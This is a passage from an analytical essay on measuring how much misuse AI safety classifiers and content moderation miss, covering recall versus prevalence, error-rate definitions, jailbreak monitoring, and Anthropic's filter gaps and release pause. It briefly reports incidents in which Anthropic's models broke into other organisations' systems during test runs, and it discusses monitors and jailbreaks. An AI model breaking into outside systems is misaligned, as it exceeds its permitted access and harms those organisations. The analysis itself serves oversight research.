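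The figures also depend on how the benchmark counts users who ask for something harmful and get a refusal. With most of the models tested, monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the records in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. The benchmark counts these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful, but an operator looking for malicious users might count them as correct.

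AI models wrote the records and marked where the harm began. When two models marked the same 40 records, they chose the same message in 27. The timing scores are therefore less certain than the plain recall figures.

### What social platforms report

Social platforms sample content that their classifiers let through to estimate prevalence, the share of views that went to content that broke the rules. Meta and Snap publish such figures, as does YouTube, which calls its version the violative view rate. The platforms sample views rather than posts, and the reference label is usually a reviewer's judgement. A change in how reviewers label can therefore look like a change in abuse, as Meta found with nudity on Instagram.

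Prevalence measures how much abuse people still see after moderation. It doesn't measure recall, because a low figure may mean that the classifier works well, that few people post abuse, or that the platform's ranking system shows abusive posts to hardly anyone.

A platform can't calculate recall from the share of views that went to abusive posts and the number of posts it removed, because the same number of views can come from a few posts or many. Suppose a platform removes 600 abusive posts before anyone sees them, and 1,000,000 of its 10 billion views, or 0.01%, go to abusive posts it missed. If each missed post got 2,500 views, there were 400 of them and recall was 60%. If each got 250 views, there were 4,000 and recall was 13%. To calculate recall by post, the platform would need a sample of posts, or the number of views received by each abusive post in its sample of views.

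Prevalence is still the better measure for many purposes, since a threat that 100,000 people see usually does more harm than one that nobody sees. Prevalence works less well for private conversations with an AI model, where a single exchange can do serious damage.

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further and requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Since early 2026, platforms have had to use a common template for these reports. But "error rate" can mean several things. For the AI service's classifier, these would all be defensible answers:

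| Meaning of "error rate" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benign exchanges that it flags | 1,400 / 999,000 | 0.14% |
| All decisions that are wrong | 1,800 / 1,000,000 | 0.18% |
| Flags that users overturn on appeal | 100 / 2,000 | 5% |
| Abusive exchanges that it misses | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |
| Flags that are wrong | 1,400 / 2,000 | 70% |

The third row uses a hypothetical 100 successful appeals from the 1,400 wrongly flagged users. The operator can calculate the appeal figure from its own records without more review, but this figure makes the classifier look far better than the share of wrong flags does. Readers can compare platforms only if each one states the numerator and denominator of its figures. Even then, measuring missed abuse requires auditing the unflagged pool, which for Reddit would have taken thousands of reviews per forum.

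### How Anthropic looks for missed misuse

A company can also look for missed misuse by running a slower, more accurate classifier over past traffic. In 2025, Anthropic described this as a possible way to find jailbreaks in use and measure how often people discover them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it had since given the method less priority because the results weren't "actionable enough".

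The report's evidence that the filters work comes instead from red-teaming, bug bounties and contractors who search the internet for jailbreaks. Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak since it introduced the upgraded filters in May 2025. It acknowledges that its contractors may have found none in private forums either because none existed or because they failed to get into the right forums.

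Anthropic also expected that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This measure of exposure over time could help assess the risk from weapons projects, which the company expects to need weeks or months of help. It can't be converted into a share of misuse caught, because a jailbreak that is public for one day might be used by no one or by hundreds of people.

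The pool also excludes some users, because Anthropic exempts certain vetted customers from the filters, including up to 10,000 users at one life sciences company. The filters' recall doesn't account for misuse by these users, so recall for the whole service could be lower.

A much larger gap became public in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the bioweapon filters didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors rate Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges there over eleven months, and the system didn't record which ones the filters would have flagged.

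Anthropic later had an AI model read everything the contractors had written. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of marked transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 62 transcripts that a model had marked, though a handful of the conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. This is good evidence about those 62 transcripts. Its value as evidence about the rest depends on the model's recall, and The Next Web mentions no review of unmarked transcripts.

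Random review could hardly have settled the matter, because even a million reviews that found no harm would be consistent, by the rule of three, with up to about 400 harmful exchanges among the 133 million. A more practical check would use the red-teaming exercises, because Anthropic knows that the participants were trying to get harmful answers. The share of their transcripts that the model flagged would roughly estimate its recall, although real offenders may write differently.

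A search can also miss cases that fall outside the data it covers. Anthropic (2026) gives an example in a study of incidents in which its models, rather than its users, broke into other organisations' systems. The company used an AI agent to search for test runs that might have had internet access, scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While preparing material for an outside evaluator, staff noticed another set of transcripts that the search had missed. A scan of those revealed a fourth incident.

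Case studies give details of misuse but, unlike flag rates, don't give a total. In its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic describes cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to judge how much AI increased the offenders' speed, scale and depth. Such cases show what kinds of misuse occur, but they can't show how many cases remain undiscovered.

### What would show that the filters had improved?

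These gaps matter for a decision Anthropic now has to make. On 30 November 2026, the company paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause will last until it has better systems for flagging harmful use, according to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported the same day that the company was delaying its latest frontier model by six weeks. Chief executive Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was "not satisfied" with progress on safety and security by January.

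A lower flag rate doesn't show that a classifier has improved. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology "fallbacks" by about 85% in the company's testing. A fallback occurs when the classifier flags a request and the system passes it to a less capable model. Most of the flags that disappeared were surely false alarms, because Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked. But if there had been 10,000 fallbacks before the update, 200 of them for harmful requests, the 1,500 that remained could include all 200 of those or none.

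Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally" respond to harmful and dual-use research content, but does not report how often it fails to. The company also rewrote the rules for which requests the classifier should catch, so some requests may have stopped being flagged because the policy changed. To separate the effect of the new rules from that of the new classifier, reviewers would have to label the same requests under both the old and new rules.

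A better test would be to run the old and new filters on the same traffic and have staff review the requests that only one filter flagged, without telling them which filter it was. This would show which filter catches more misuse, but not how much misuse both miss.

Random audits are unlikely to fill that gap for the most serious misuse. If both filters miss two such requests per million exchanges, reviewers would have to read about 1.5 million unflagged exchanges for a 95% chance of finding one. Red-teaming is more informative if attackers of similar skill spend similar time on both filters and the company sets both to flag the same share of real traffic, since otherwise the new filter could look stronger just because it blocks more.

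Neither test covers the models that Anthropic is holding back. Its current traffic comes from existing models, and a more capable one may attract different offenders with more ambitious requests. Anthropic could learn more by releasing a new model to a limited group first and repeating the comparison on their traffic, but vetted early customers are probably the least likely to misuse it.
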